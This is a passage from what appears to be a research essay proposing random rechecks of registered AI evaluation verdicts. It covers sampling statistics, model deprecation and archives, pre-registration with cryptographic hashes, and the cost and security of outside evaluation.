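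The middle row is the hardest to measure. A team working a year later may know which methods worked, and could find in a day what would have taken months at the time. The organisers could recruit people who haven't seen the later results and allow them only methods published before the test date, but they can't remove ideas those people have already picked up.

Each set-up should get the same number of attempts, the same computing budget and the same amount of staff time. Tokens are a reasonable measure of computation when the set-ups use the same model snapshot. Neither tokens nor dollars are entirely fair for comparing different models, so the study should report both.

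A recheck that only added better elicitation would find only underestimates. To find overestimates, the team also needs new tasks of the same difficulty that cannot have leaked, and people to check the transcripts for cheating and grading errors. The team should choose its prompts on one set of tasks and score them on another, so that it doesn't mistake a lucky prompt for a better one. It should then publish every result by a fixed date, including the verdicts the recheck found accurate. FrontierMath Erdős does much of this for mathematics, and open contests could supply some of the rechecking teams.

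### What 40 rechecks could establish

Suppose developers register 400 verdicts and the organisers recheck 40 at random, using the best tools of the test date. They find 12 that were too low, 3 that were too high and 25 within ten points of the new result. The earlier public record of 100 verdicts had the same numbers of known errors, but it supported much weaker conclusions:

| | Public record | Random sample |
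|---|---|---|
| Verdicts checked | 15 of 100, all known errors | 40 of 400, chosen at random |
| Share that was too low | 12% to 97% | 18% to 45% |
| Share that was too high | 3% to 88% | 3% to 20% |

The ranges for the random sample are 95% confidence intervals, so they would narrow as the sample grew, unlike the limits for the public record.

The sample also provides fairly good evidence about the direction of error. If the two kinds of error were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only about 3.5% of the time. But changing one verdict from "too low" to "too high" would make the split 11 to 4 and raise that probability to 12%. The people who classify the results should therefore not know which score came from the original test.

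Missing models could also overturn the conclusion. If 10 of the 25 accurate verdicts had concerned snapshots that no longer existed, the organisers could not have confirmed them. They would have had to allow for the worst case, in which all 10 were too high and overestimates outnumbered underestimates by 13 to 12.

A smaller imbalance between underestimates and overestimates would take a larger sample to detect. If underestimates were really twice as common, the study would need about 70 errors for an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance. At the error rate in the example, that means rechecking about 180 verdicts.

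All these figures are for one set of reference conditions. The organisers would have to report the direction of error separately for any other conditions, such as ordinary use.

### Archives and access

Developers are retiring many of the models that such a study would need. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists scheduled shutdown dates of 23 October 2026 for o1, o4-mini and GPT-4 Turbo, and 11 December for o3 and the original GPT-5. Customers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can test how well a retired GPT-4 Turbo would have done on CyberSecEval 2 with a simple scaffold.

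This has harmed research before. Blankvoort's *The benefits of open-source AI* reports that OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it would withdraw Codex, an early programming model that nearly a hundred papers had used.

Anthropic comes closer to keeping an archive, having promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. But keeping the weights doesn't give researchers access to them, and Anthropic says that the cost of serving old models grows roughly in proportion to their number. Researchers can still request API access to Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models. It has historically deprecated most models about a year after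 their release, so a study that rechecked verdicts a year later would often come too late.

### Registers and outside evaluators

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes the closest existing scheme for registration. Evaluators set their goals, design the test and register a plan before running the test, then document and justify any changes. The protocol covers single evaluations, so someone would still have to collect the verdicts and draw the sample.

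Few evaluators seem to register anything. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require it. In Reuel and colleagues' database, the field for a registration link was empty for all 635 benchmarks. An empty field doesn't prove that no registration exists, but evaluators also omit much simpler information. In 96.5% of the results, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing.

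The European Union's code of practice would provide some of the other parts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers who follow the code must assess risks before releasing a model and before significant updates. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Random rechecks of old verdicts would go beyond these duties.

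### Cost, secrecy and security

Computation might cost little. Forty rechecks, each with six combinations of model and tools, would require 240 runs. These would cost about $21,000 at $87 each, the price of the Claude Code run on CORE-Bench, or $4.8 million at $20,000 each, roughly the price of GPT-6 Astra's original run on FrontierMath Erdős. Skilled labour may be the greater expense. If each recheck took one team five weeks, as the improved agent for InterCode-CTF did, the team would need almost four years to complete all 40.

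Developers have good reasons to keep some of the material secret. Published test questions can leak into training data, and a detailed account of a dangerous test could help attackers. A cryptographic hash partly solves this problem. It is a short code calculated from a document, and any change to the document changes the code. An evaluator could publish the hash before the release and later show the document to an auditor, who could confirm that nobody had altered it. A project seeking funds on Manifund is building a system for such advance commitments, but says adoption is close to zero. A hash alone would not stop a developer from registering ten different verdicts and revealing only the one that proved right, so the register must also show how many each developer has filed.

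OpenAI's deployment simulation also relies on private data, since only OpenAI can use its customers' conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the simulations still predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons. Outsiders could therefore make rough forecasts without OpenAI's data. OpenAI has continued to use its own method, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal programming tasks for that model.

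Keeping the models secure while letting outsiders recheck the results is harder. The most informative archive would include helpful-only versions, which will attempt dangerous tasks, so anyone who stole one would have a model without safeguards. Government institutes or approved contractors could run the tests on the developer's servers and publish only the direction and size of each error. Readers couldn't repeat the tests, so they would have to trust the testers.

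A first study could avoid many of these obstacles by running ordinary programming and mathematics tests on open-weight models. It would be cheaper and anyone could check it, but its result might not hold for the dangerous capabilities of closed models, where an error matters most.
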